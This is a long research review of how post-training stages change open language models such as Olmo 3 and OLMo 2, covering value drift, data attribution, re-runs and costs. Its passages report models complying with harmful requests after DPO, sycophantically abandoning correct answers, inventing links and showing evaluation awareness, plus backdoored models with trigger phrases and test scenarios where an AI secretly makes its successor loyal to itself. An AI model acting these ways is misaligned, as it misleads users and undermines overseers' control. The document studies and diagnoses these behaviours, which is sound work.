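The researchers repeated the test on the base model and after Think SFT, Instruct SFT, DPO and RLVR. Safety-related values rose during SFT, whose data includes examples written for safety, then fell during DPO. Instruct SFT and DPO changed the ranking most, and RLVR changed it least. They suggest that RLVR did little because its rewards are all verifiable, but this can't be the full reason if a language model scored some of the answers.

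*Value Drifts* (2025) tracked a model's values through post-training by measuring its stance on questions such as whether to stop immigration. Sun and colleagues later asked whether the change could have been predicted from the preference data alone.

### Predicting the change from the pairs

The prediction uses only the preference pairs and the SFT model, before any DPO. It has four steps:

1. Run both answers in each pair through the SFT model, average the activations over each answer, and subtract the rejected average from the chosen one. For pair $i$ this gives a difference $d_i$.
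2. Compute a direction $v$ for each value from the model's activations on the test's sample answers.
3. Take the dot product $d_i \cdot v$, which is large when the chosen answer differs from the rejected one in the direction of that value.
4. Average over all $N$ pairs and rank the values by the result, $p_v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i d_i \cdot v$.

Suppose activations had only two dimensions and the dataset had three pairs, with differences (−2, 1), (−1, 2) and (1, 0). The directions in this table are also invented.

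| Value | Direction | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxury | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Goal orientation | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Trauma responsiveness | (1, 0) | −2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −0.67 |

The method predicts that luxury will gain most and trauma responsiveness least. Goal orientation has a positive average, but the method doesn't predict that it will rise, because the value directions may share a component that almost any dataset would match. Since the method predicts only the order, the researchers scored the predictions with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted and actual orders are identical. If goal orientation gained most and luxury second most, the correlation in this example would be 0.5.

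For Olmo 3's DPO stage, the correlation was 0.741. The averaging in step 4 reduces the whole dataset to a single average difference, here (−0.67, 1). That may be why a random 1% of the data gave much the same predictions.

Sun and colleagues found that most of the change over DPO came from the model refusing less often, which makes the result less impressive than it looks. For some values, the sample answers that favour the value most are usually refusals. Someone who guessed that DPO would reduce refusals could also do well by ranking the values by how often those answers are refusals. The method does predict whether refusals will rise or fall, but it failed on both of Olmo 3's SFT stages, and the fuller write-up calls the overall results "somewhat inconclusive".

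A larger test also suggests that the DPO stage was an easy case. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo 3 and Qwen3 base models on one value at a time, for 49 values, and measured how each model's adherence to 66 values changed. The best activation-based methods predicted these changes with a correlation of 0.45, against a ceiling of about 0.89 for methods of this type. Comparing the values' written descriptions reached only 0.05. Predicting many separate changes is harder than ranking values in the DPO stage, where most of them moved with refusal.

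#### Retraining with the labels swapped

The correlation of 0.741 doesn't show that the pairs caused the change, but the researchers also retrained the SFT model on altered data. When they swapped the chosen and rejected labels in a smaller DPO set of 16,000 pairs, values associated with refusal rose. With the original labels, the same pairs changed the values less, and less predictably. So the direction of the labels matters, and it seems easier to make this SFT model more cautious than less cautious.

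They also trained it on Anthropic's public preference data. One run, on pairs meant to teach harmlessness, exposed a weakness in the method. The chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones, so the differences pointed towards safety, but the model became less safe. Even the chosen answers were much less safe than what the model would have written itself. Any prediction based only on the difference between chosen and rejected answers can go wrong in this way.

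The altered models are also public. The Hugging Face page *Olmo-HH-Helpful*, by xiaoqingsun004, hosts a model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, along with four variants.

### Removing the pairs behind lost refusals

If refusals fall during DPO, the next step is to find the preference pairs responsible. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, did this for OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model complied with certain harmful requests that the SFT model had refused, but only if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

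Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 such prompts and averaged the difference in activations between the DPO model's answer and the SFT model's. They then compared this direction with the chosen-minus-rejected difference for each of the 378,000 preference pairs. In the pairs that matched best, the prompt was harmful or explicit, the chosen answer complied and the rejected answer refused.

Any ranking like this puts some pairs at the top, so finding plausible ones there proves little. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* points out that the ranking also has a bottom, and in the OLMo 2 data the pairs there favour refusal, in one case refusal to write a sarcastic review of a children's programme. The ranking doesn't explain why the pairs that favour compliance outweighed those that favour refusal, so Xiao and Aranguri changed the data in three ways and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint each time.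 They tested the new models on 120 prompts from real users.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers | Cost in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | None found in mathematics or instruction following |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% | A small drop in grade-school mathematics |
| Leave out four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% | No drop in grade-school mathematics |

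The first row is strong evidence that those pairs caused much of the behaviour. They made up 8% of the data, and removing them eliminated almost two thirds of the behaviour without making the model refuse more harmless requests.

Xiao and Aranguri take the label-swapping result as a sign that many pairs were mislabelled. But training on the swapped pairs rewards refusal directly, so it would reduce compliance even if the original labels were defensible. For example, one of the top-ranked prompts asks for a poem mocking a public figure's looks, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a model should write it.

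### Predictive data debugging

Xiao and Aranguri needed a DPO model that already misbehaved. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead tried to find problems before running DPO. Their employer, Goodfire, calls this approach predictive data debugging. They ran most of their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, which they trained on Dolci's SFT data and then on a Dolci preference set of about 260,000 pairs.

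They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features. Each feature tends to be active on one recognisable kind of text, such as refusals or religious writing. Their main method has four steps:

1. Group features that tend to be active together, so that each group stands for a broader concept.
2. Group preference pairs whose answers involve similar concepts, ignoring which answer was chosen.
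3. For each pair, give a feature +1 if it is active only in the chosen answer, −1 if only in the rejected answer, and 0 otherwise. Average these over the features in a concept to get $u$.
4. Compare the average $u$ inside a group of pairs with the average over all other pairs: $\Delta = \bar{u}_{\text{inside}} - \bar{u}_{\text{outside}}$.

Suppose the refusal concept has four features, and in one pair three of them are active only in the rejected answer and the fourth is active in neither answer. Then $u$ is −0.75. If $u$ averages −0.5 over a group of pairs about harmful requests and −0.1 over the other pairs, $\Delta$ is −0.4, so DPO should make the model refuse harmful requests less often. Subtracting the average over the other pairs matters because chosen answers may activate more features of every kind simply by being longer.

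After running DPO, Bhalla and colleagues compared the predicted shifts with the actual differences between the SFT and DPO models' answers. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation between concepts ($R^2 = 0.9$). A second version groups pairs by prompt and so can detect changes limited to one topic. Its $R^2$ was 0.58. The groups often contain only about 0.1% of the data (roughly 260 pairs), which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

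These figures are correlations. The researchers sampled the answers on prompts from Dolci itself, so the predictions may be less accurate on requests unlike those in the training data.

#### The lost refusals, and what repaired them

The method predicted that DPO on Dolci would weaken refusals, and tests on standard collections of harmful requests confirmed it. Bhalla and colleagues found that refusals weakened in Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. The 70B model used Tülu 3's preference data instead of Dolci, according to *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's plainer account of the work. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, which was a welcome change.

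This doesn't contradict the rise in the 7B Think model's safety score after DPO, since the Dolci set used here matches the Instruct branch's preference data in size.

Many of the responsible pairs present a harmful request as part of a story or hypothetical scenario. The chosen answer goes along with it and the rejected answer refuses. Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways to stop the model learning this:

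- Data filtering removes the pairs before DPO. It reduced the loss, but it can only block what those pairs would have taught, so it offers no way to make refusals stronger than before.
- Reward shaping keeps the pairs but changes the reward to $r' = r - \lambda s$, where $s$ measures how strongly an answer shows a concept and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. Reversing the sign rewards the concept instead.
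- Activation steering pushes the model's activations along a refusal direction during training. Pushing on the chosen answers worked poorly, apparently because the model learned to counteract it. Pushing on the rejected answers worked better.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training and leaves it out afterwards, so that the model has less reason to adopt the behaviour in general. It gave no consistent improvement.

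Only reward shaping fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests without also raising refusals of harmless ones. It kept much of DPO's gain on general benchmarks, and a larger $\lambda$ produced more refusals but lowered accuracy further. Goodfire is more optimistic in its plainer account, where it claims a performance boost similar to ordinary DPO's without the loss of safety.

Because the researchers retrained the models, these results show what the interventions caused. They are weaker evidence about particular preference pairs, since reward shaping can strengthen refusals beyond anything in the data. The retraining on OLMo 2 shows more clearly that specific pairs caused a loss of refusals.

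#### Stories that nobody was monitoring

Developers routinely test for lost refusals, so they would probably have noticed this problem anyway. The method also revealed a behaviour that they would be unlikely to test for. One group of Dolci pairs contains requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills nearby fish. The chosen answers are vivid, detailed stories, and the rejected answers are polite refusals. After DPO, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically.

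In its account of Goodfire's work, Ai2 (2026) describes this as a change in Olmo, but Bhalla and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B trained on Olmo's data.

The DPO model also changed in three other narrow ways. It praised users who sent it nonsensical physics theories. It added more links when people asked for help with sensitive problems, and the links almost always led to pages that didn't exist. It also became better at naming the benchmark a question came from, which could contribute to evaluation awareness. Scores on general sycophancy tests hardly changed, so those tests would not have revealed the flattery about physics.

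Finding these changes was easier than undoing them. The best intervention reduced all four on average, but only the fall in invented links was statistically reliable. When the researchers removed matching fan fiction from the preference data, DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They then found a much larger group of similar stories in the SFT data. The model had already learned to write them, so other fiction in the preference data could have strengthened that tendency.

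Bhalla and colleagues tested the interventions on a known problem by planting traits in 5% of the SFT and preference prompts. One trait, a habit of mentioning goblins, then appeared in about half of the model's answers to unrelated questions. Most of the interventions greatly reduced the planted traits. The researchers built the interventions using examples they already had of each trait, so the experiment tests removing a trait more than finding one.

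Goodfire has published a viewer of the Dolci groups that marks whether each pattern has the same sign in both halves of the data. A pattern whose sign differs between the halves is probably noise.

### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

The story cluster is easy to recognise once found. Camila Blank and colleagues describe a harder case in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked Olmo 3 7B Instruct 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to each answer in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a flat demand for a correction. The SFT model gave up its correct answer 12% of the time and the DPO model 32%.

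Nothing in the preference data appears to teach the model to give in to users. Only 4% of the pairs are multi-turn conversations. In the 11 pairs where a user corrects a fact, both answers comply, and the chosen one is just better written. The researchers also had a language model check every pair, and it found agreement with the user's views in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair accepted a false claim from the user, it was chosen only 10.6% of the time.

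#### What the student learns from two teachers

Blank and colleagues propose an explanation that starts with the models that wrote the answers. In about half of the preference pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. On the same test, the 32B model gave in 22.5 times as often as the 0.6B model.

Let $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ be the probabilities that the chosen and rejected teachers would write answer $y$. Given two answers, one from each teacher, the probability that $y_1$ came from the chosen teacher is

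$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2) + p_R(y_1)\,p_C(y_2)} = \sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \ln\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right).$$

The DPO loss has the same form, with $\beta \ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of $\ln(p_C/p_R)$. A model can therefore minimise the loss by shifting its own probabilities in proportion to the log-ratio of its teachers' probabilities. If it extends that shift to situations missing from the data, it will also move towards the chosen teacher's way of handling objections. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that the shift will extend to those situations, so an experiment was needed to test whether it does.

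The researchers had nine models write new answers to the same prompts and trained 15 DPO models on different pairs of teachers. The log-ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates, $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. The original Qwen teachers had a log-ratio of $\ln 22.5 \approx 3.1$, and the model trained on their pairs was sycophantic 35% of the time. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels changed the log-ratio to −3.1 and lowered the trained model's rate to 0.6%, compared with 12% for the SFT model.

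These retraining results are evidence that the choice of teachers and the direction of the labels determine how far the model gives in. They are weaker evidence that the teachers' sycophancy is the cause, because larger models tended to be more sycophantic. The ratio therefore also partly measures the gap in ability, and swapping the labels reverses the differences in both sycophancy and ability. Retraining with two equally capable teachers that have different rates of sycophancy would separate the explanations.

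In the item maps, multi-turn conversations seemed a possible reason for DPO's large effect on the Instruct models, and the runs partly test this. Training on only the Qwen pairs, which don't include Dolci's special multi-turn set, produced more sycophancy than training on the full data. Those conversations therefore can't be necessary for the overall rise, though they might still affect which questions the model gives in on.

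Contrast between the answers also seems to matter. SFT on the chosen answers alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, while six other methods that train on both good and bad answers matched or exceeded DPO. Results were similar for Tülu 3 8B, which has a different base model. Its official DPO stage, which used answers from many models, slightly reduced sycophancy, but the rate more than doubled when the researchers had the two Qwen models rewrite the answers.

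#### Why filtering failed

Blank and colleagues tried to remove the responsible pairs with the probe method that had worked on OLMo 2's lost refusals, but sycophancy didn't fall even after they removed 60,000 pairs. A random sample of about 75,000 Qwen pairs was enough to reach the full DPO model's rate, which suggests that the signal is spread thinly across many pairs. If so, any filter would have to discard most of the dataset to remove it.

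Selecting pairs worked no better. The researchers scored each pair by how much an instruction describing sycophancy would favour the chosen answer over the rejected one. With Olmo 3's own settings, training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs produced no more sycophancy than training on 25,000 random ones.

Filtering can also work less well than expected in SFT. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes a small SFT run on an Olmo model. Researchers scored 25,000 examples for their likely contribution to each behaviour, removed the highest-scoring ones, and retrained. They then compared the result with that of removing examples at random.

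The Qwen result limits what an audit can find by reading preference pairs, whether the reader is a person or a language model. It may also limit predictive data debugging. Bhalla and colleagues found little clearly sycophantic data outside the physics group and little change on their general tests, which don't measure the same thing as tests that use repeated objections. An auditor could instead test the models that wrote the answers, but would have to think of testing for sycophancy. Using answers from many models also seems to help, since training on only the half of Dolci's pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from a pool of 23 models produced less than half the usual increase in sycophancy.

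### Looking at the weights instead

An auditor who has two checkpoints but no data can compare their weights. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract a layer's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{post}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

The sum on the right is a singular value decomposition, which splits the change into separate directions and ranks them by size. Fine-tuning changed the layer's output most along the vectors $u_i$ with the largest $\sigma_i$. The researchers record how strongly ordinary conversations activate each direction and flag any input that falls outside the usual range. On models secretly trained to drop their safeguards when a trigger phrase appears, this caught 93% to 100% of the triggered answers, with a false alarm rate below 1%.

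They also applied it to Olmo, Llama and Qwen models and found signs of training on mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. For Olmo, they could check whether the training data contained relevant examples. These checks connect a direction to a topic, but showing that particular examples produced the direction would require retraining.

With Ai2's stage checkpoints, a researcher could subtract the SFT weights from the DPO weights to study the DPO stage alone. It is unclear whether this would reveal the sycophancy learned from the two Qwen models, because a tendency to give in appears only when someone objects, whereas mathematics, emoji and image prompts are visible in the text itself.

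## Studies that re-run or alter the pipeline

The sycophancy and refusal experiments retrained a single stage on edited preference pairs. Researchers also re-run public recipes to get checkpoints the original developer didn't publish, to change something earlier in the pipeline, or to see how much the outcome varies with the random seed. The results are useful only if the new run is close enough to the old one, which is hard to check without the original settings and logs.

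### Denser checkpoints during SFT

OpenEuroLLM's *OLMo-3-7B-Think-SFT Training Checkpoints* contains 20 checkpoints from a rerun of Olmo 3 7B's Think SFT. OpenEuroLLM, a European project that builds open language models, started from Ai2's base model, trained on the same Dolci dataset, and copied the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs from the Olmo 3 paper. The run lasted 42,856 steps, or about 45 billion tokens. The early checkpoints are closer together because the model changes most at the start. The first three come from steps 500, 1,000 and 2,000, and the last two are almost 5,000 steps apart.

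OpenEuroLLM checked its repeat by having a language model judge it against Ai2's official SFT model on two sets of chat prompts, and concluded that it had reproduced the original. This is decent evidence about general chat quality, but the two models could still differ in how often they do something rare, such as remark that they are being tested. Anyone studying a rare behaviour should first measure it in both the repeat's last checkpoint and Ai2's official model.

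OpenEuroLLM's *OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT Training Checkpoints* adds four checkpoints from the next round of SFT, at steps 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 3,252. This run started from the last Think checkpoint, as in Ai2's recipe, so the two sets cover both rounds. Researchers could use them to find out in which round Maruyama and Pace's harmfulness direction shifted, and how suddenly.

For the 32B model, cbai-eval-awareness re-ran only the first 100 steps of Think SFT and saved the model at steps 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, the June 2026 study described earlier, found that the rate of remarks about being tested had already risen sharply by step 1,000 of SFT, so the changes of interest may have come before then. The re-run used Ai2's training code, its pre-tokenized data and the same data order. Researchers can therefore look up which examples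 the model had seen by step 25 and how many mention a test.

If the rate jumps within those 100 steps, SFT probably brought out a habit that the base model already had. A slower rise would make it more likely that the model learned the remark from DeepSeek-R1's answers. The checkpoints come without results or a comparison with Ai2's run. A direct comparison isn't easy because the re-run stops long before step 1,000.

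People outside Ai2 can also extend a training stage. Ai2 ran three extra weeks of RLVR only on the 32B Think model, but LukasHug describes *Olmo 3.1 7B Think* as a 7B model made by "pure continued RLVR". If it continued from Ai2's 7B model with the same prompts, researchers could check whether the changes between Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1 also appear at the smaller size.

### What one exposure to a document leaves behind

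Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, investigated whether it is possible to tell that a model was trained on a particular document. Copyright disputes and checks for benchmark contamination often depend on the answer. A clean test needs two models that differ only in whether they were trained on the document, and Ai2 had already released one of them.

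Banaei and colleagues repeated all 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's mid-training with 0.135% of the tokens replaced. They loaded the checkpoint from just before that stage, with its optimizer state, and rebuilt the data order from random seed 42, which had been used to mid-train the released model. The replacements came from 7,814 pairs of documents matched by source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document in each pair went into the training data.

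For each document $d$, the gain is the difference in average log-probability per token between the altered model and Ai2's:

$$\tau(d) = L_{\text{altered}}(d) - L_{\text{Ai2}}(d).$$

The effect of training on a document is the gain of the inserted document minus the gain of its held-out partner, averaged over the pairs. Held-out arXiv papers gained 0.042 although neither model had seen them, because the altered model had trained on many other arXiv papers. The inserted arXiv papers gained only 0.023 more than that. Comparing the two models on inserted papers alone would have given an effect of 0.065, almost three times as large.

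Across the 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model and appeared once, the effect was 0.022, which makes each token about 2% more likely. This effect is clear on average but of little use for detecting whether the model trained on a single document. With Ai2's model as the reference, an inserted document scored above a held-out one 76.7% of the time, but a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents. By contrast, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection.

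The step checkpoints show that the model forgot more of the documents inserted early than of those inserted late. The traces of documents inserted before step 4,000 peaked at 0.084 and kept only 21% of that by the end of mid-training, while those of documents inserted after step 20,000 peaked at 0.022 and kept 82%. Both ended at about 0.018, so measuring only at the end would misleadingly suggest that the model had forgotten nothing. Early documents left a stronger trace at first because the learning rate was higher, and that trace then had longer to fade.

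#### Matching the post-training to Ai2's logs

Banaei and colleagues then post-trained both models with OLMo 2's full recipe, using the same data, order and seeds. They trained the control themselves instead of using Ai2's finished Instruct model, so any departure from Ai2's recipe would affect both models.

For DPO, they compared their settings with the configuration that Ai2 had logged publicly. The settings matched except for the starting model, names and file paths, and both runs took 2,905 steps. They also used file fingerprints in the log to confirm that the tokenizers matched.

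The SFT log shows that Ai2 summed the loss over all tokens, while the version of Open Instruct that Banaei and colleagues used averages it within each small batch by default. Lambert and colleagues had run into the same problem with Tülu 3. Banaei and colleagues used the average for both of their models, so it can't explain a difference between those two, but their SFT doesn't exactly repeat Ai2's. Without the log, someone who noticed that their SFT model behaved differently from Ai2's might have blamed the seed.

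For the RLVR runs, Ai2 had published neither the logged settings nor the code version. Its published commands set the learning rate to $5 \times 10^{-7}$, but its experiment names include $7 \times 10^{-7}$ and $9 \times 10^{-7}$. Banaei and colleagues followed the commands, but outsiders can't tell whether Ai2 did.

Configuration files aren't always reliable either. The one for mid-training gives an auxiliary loss term a weight of $10^{-5}$, but the code uses $10^{-4}$ instead. A re-run with Ai2's code repeats this error, while a new implementation written from the file would use $10^{-5}$.

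| Stage | Average effect of training on a document | Inserted document scores higher | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | 0.0221 | 76.7% | 3.8% |
| SFT | 0.0155 | 73.1% | 3.7% |
| DPO | 0.0199 | 70.8% | 4.8% |
| RLVR, at the step Ai2 released | 0.0196 | 69.7% | 4.7% |

SFT removed 30% of the average effect, and DPO restored most of that loss. But the documents with the strongest traces changed, and the correlation between a pair's effect before post-training and after DPO was only 0.34. Post-training therefore doesn't hide that a model trained on a collection, but changes which individual documents one could identify.

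Banaei and colleagues changed the SFT and DPO code only to keep intermediate checkpoints and fix the name of the output folder. They saved the model every 1,000 steps of SFT, 500 of DPO and 200 of RLVR. They plan to release the altered mid-training checkpoints and the post-trained models, but it is unclear whether that includes the checkpoints from partway through a stage, of which the five from within DPO would be especially welcome.

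### Which prompts did the RL stage train on?

GRPO gets no signal from a prompt whose rollouts all earn the same reward, so the published list of RL prompts doesn't show which prompts the model learned from.

In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) built a benchmark for detecting post-training data. They trained Olmo 3 7B models on the Dolci Instruct data for SFT, DPO and RL, and at each stage held out 250 examples in each of four areas, including mathematics and coding. The benchmark tests whether a detection method can tell the held-out examples from an equal number that the model trained on. During RL, they recorded which prompts gave a non-zero advantage and drew the test's trained-on examples only from those.

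If a model solves a prompt with probability $p$ and the reward is all or nothing, a group of eight rollouts gives a non-zero advantage with probability

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

| Chance of solving the prompt | Chance that the group gives a signal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% |
| 1% or 99% | 8% |

Without this record, the test would have counted as training data prompts that barely affected the model, and detection methods would have looked worse than they are. Some prompts may never have come up, because the run lasted only 450 steps with a batch size of 64. If the batch size counts prompts, the model saw about 28,800 of the 170,000 prompts in the dataset, or 17%.

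The same problem affects anyone who searches Dolci's RL prompts for the source of a behaviour. A suspicious prompt may have had no influence, and a list of the prompts that gave a signal in a re-run only partly helps. If the model solves a prompt 90% of the time, two independent groups of rollouts would agree only about half the time on whether it gave a signal. Outsiders would need the rewards from Ai2's run to find out which prompts shaped Ai2's model.

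Even with the better labels, detection mostly failed. The best method had an average AUROC of 0.529, barely above chance, and classifiers given only the text did about as well. With 250 examples on each side, a single score varies by about 0.026 by chance, so most of the individual results mean little. An exception is the best method's 0.618 on general questions after SFT, which probably reflects a real trace.

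Smaller experiments can make these methods look much more effective. When Zhang and colleagues trained on 10,000 SFT examples, one standard method averaged 0.80, but with 100,000 its average fell to 0.50. Outsiders therefore can't rely on these methods to recover a developer's undisclosed post-training data.

WildTrace's pipeline is less continuous than its main text suggests. According to the appendix, DPO started from Ai2's own SFT model and RL from Ai2's DPO model. Ai2 had trained those models on the full data of the earlier stages, and Dolci's SFT and DPO sets draw on many of the same collections. A prompt held out of DPO may therefore have appeared in SFT, which would make it harder to distinguish from the prompts used in DPO. The SFT run started from the base model and skipped Ai2's earlier round of Think SFT.

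### The same post-training on different pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) kept post-training fixed and varied the AI-related text in the base model's training data. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on ordinary text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. For other models, they added synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves either badly or well. These documents made up about 1% of the text when the researchers spread them through all of training.

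In each test question, the model chooses between two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. Tice and colleagues based the synthetic documents on the scenarios in 2,671 of these questions and held out another 1,503 with no matching documents.

For post-training, they used the Dolci Instruct SFT and DPO data with settings close to Olmo 3's. They left out RLVR, added multiple-choice questions to the SFT data, and cut the maximum DPO length from 8,192 tokens to 2,048, which still fits 87% of the answers. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents. The second score column uses the system prompt "You are an AI assistant", and the third adds that the assistant is helpful, honest and harmless.

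| What the base model read about AI | Base | After SFT and DPO | With "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Most of it removed | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Extra bad behaviour, throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Extra bad behaviour, at the end only | 73.5% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| Extra good behaviour, throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Extra good behaviour, at the end only | 0.9% | 14.4% | 9.4% |

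The documents about good behaviour had a large effect that lasted through post-training. The effect also appeared on questions without matching documents, where the rate after SFT and DPO was 9.6%, against 38.8% for ordinary text, so the model hadn't merely memorised answers to the test.

The documents about bad behaviour made the base model slightly less aligned when they were spread throughout training, but after post-training it chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target. When the documents came only at the end of training, the model was still less aligned after post-training. So the base model's score alone doesn't predict which model will be better aligned, even after identical post-training.

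The test format may explain some of the gap in scores between the good-behaviour and ordinary-text models. The researchers presented every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would score exactly 50%. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest bias towards one position, which would have pulled its score towards 50%. Its actual tendency to misbehave could therefore be lower than its score of 41%.

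The baseline also seems unusually poor. Under the same system prompt, Ai2's own post-trained Olmo 3 7B chose the misaligned action 13.6% of the time, close to the rate for the models trained on synthetic documents about good behaviour. Olmo 3 had a different, more capable base model and a fuller post-training recipe that included RLVR. Adding the synthetic documents to a stronger pipeline might therefore help much less.

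Tice and colleagues report scores only before SFT and after DPO, so their table doesn't show how much each stage changed them. This matters most for the model trained on text about good behaviour at the very end, whose score rose from 0.9% to 14.4%. If most of that rise came during SFT, the first thing to check would be the examples the model learned to imitate. In a later experiment, the researchers trained the finished models further on multiple-choice questions and Python code, and the scores stayed close to their post-training levels.

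### A trajectory is one run

None of these re-runs repeated post-training with several seeds. Zhang and colleagues averaged their scores over three seeds, but the seeds applied only to the detection methods, which they ran on finished models. Tice and colleagues calculated error margins across eight ways of presenting each question, and they note that they couldn't afford more pretraining runs. Ai2's released trajectories also lack repeated seeds, and adding checkpoints doesn't make up for that.

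Suppose we measure how often a model shows some behaviour at checkpoint $t$ of a run with seed $s$:

$$y_{s,t} = \mu_t + b_s + e_{s,t}.$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average over all possible seeds, $b_s$ is how far this run lies above or below it, and $e_{s,t}$ is noise at one checkpoint. Averaging $K$ checkpoints from a single run gives an error with variance

$$\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{K}.$$

Averaging more checkpoints from one run reduces only the second term. If runs typically differ by 2 points and checkpoints within a run by 3, the average of ten checkpoints from one run is off by about 2.2 points. Treating the ten as independent samples would give an error of 0.95. Three checkpoints from three different seeds would do slightly better than all ten, with an error of about 2.1. The formula also underestimates the single run's error, because neighbouring checkpoints share most of their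 training and their noise tends to be correlated.

The three 70B SFT runs that Lambert and colleagues did for Tülu 3 give a rough estimate of $\sigma_b$. Their scores have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so two runs that differ only in seed would typically score almost 2 points apart. The 8B runs varied much less, so researchers can't assume that one model's variation applies to another. Each score is also an average over many benchmarks, and such averages tend to vary less than measurements of a single behaviour.

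Banaei and colleagues could check the effect of the seed during mid-training because Ai2 had released another OLMo 2 1B run with the same data in a different order. On documents that neither run had seen, the two differed by only 0.0001 on average. Replacing the original control with this run left the estimated effect of training on a document at 0.022. This suggests that the choice of control run matters little, but the altered model comes from only one run.

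Researchers can also compare Ai2's Think SFT run with OpenEuroLLM's repeat of it. Wherever Ai2 has published a step checkpoint, they can measure the same behaviour in both models at about the same step. The difference would be a rough guide to how much repeated runs vary, because it would also include the effects of hardware and of any settings that OpenEuroLLM didn't match.

Fixing the seed may not be enough to reproduce an RL run. The RLVR code that Banaei and colleagues used, like Olmo 3's, generated answers while the weights were changing, so small differences in timing could change an answer and its reward. Only repeated runs, like those in SimHack, can show how much this affects the results.

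DPO is probably the most useful stage to repeat next, because several findings about Olmo 3 depend on a single DPO checkpoint. A few runs with different seeds would show whether the observed changes are larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

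## What it costs to train, re-run or read a trajectory

Repeating Olmo 3's DPO stage with new seeds takes relatively little compute for an experiment on a 32B model. Repeating the reinforcement learning behind Olmo 3.1 would take about 120 times as much. Testing ten checkpoints that Ai2 has already published can take less compute than either.

Some developers report costs in dollars, while others report the number of GPUs and days used. The figures below convert these costs to GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour) and then to dollars at two prices per GPU-hour.

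Ettinger and colleagues price an hour on an Nvidia H100 at $2, which is now near the bottom of the market. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), a guide on the blog of the GPU rental company Akash, gives a range of about $2 to $12 and a median near $3.39. Amazon charges $5.97 for capacity that customers book and pay for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rental prices have risen 40% and attributes the increase to demand for coding agents and open models.

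The $2 price makes the results comparable with Ai2's own, and $3.39 is closer to what an outsider would pay now. Small studies can use cheaper chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a November 2026 median of $1.60 for a group that includes the H100 as well as older or smaller chips such as the A100 and L40S.

### Training and re-running

The second column of this table shows what the developers report. The GPU-hours and the last two columns are calculated from it, assuming eight GPUs per node (one server).

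| Run | Reported | GPU-hours | At $2 | At $3.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero 3B | Under $30, on two GPUs | Unknown | | |
| Tina, full run with evaluation | $31, on L40S GPUs at about $1 an hour | 31 | | |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, 7B or 14B | 16 H100s for 15 hours | 240 | $480 | $810 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, 32B | 64 H100s for 1.5 days | 2,304 | $4,600 | $7,800 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | 16 nodes, 1,200 steps | About 27,600 (rough estimate) | $55,000 | $94,000 |
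| Olmo 3 7B Think, one pass of RL | 5 nodes for 7 days | 6,720 | $13,400 | $22,800 |
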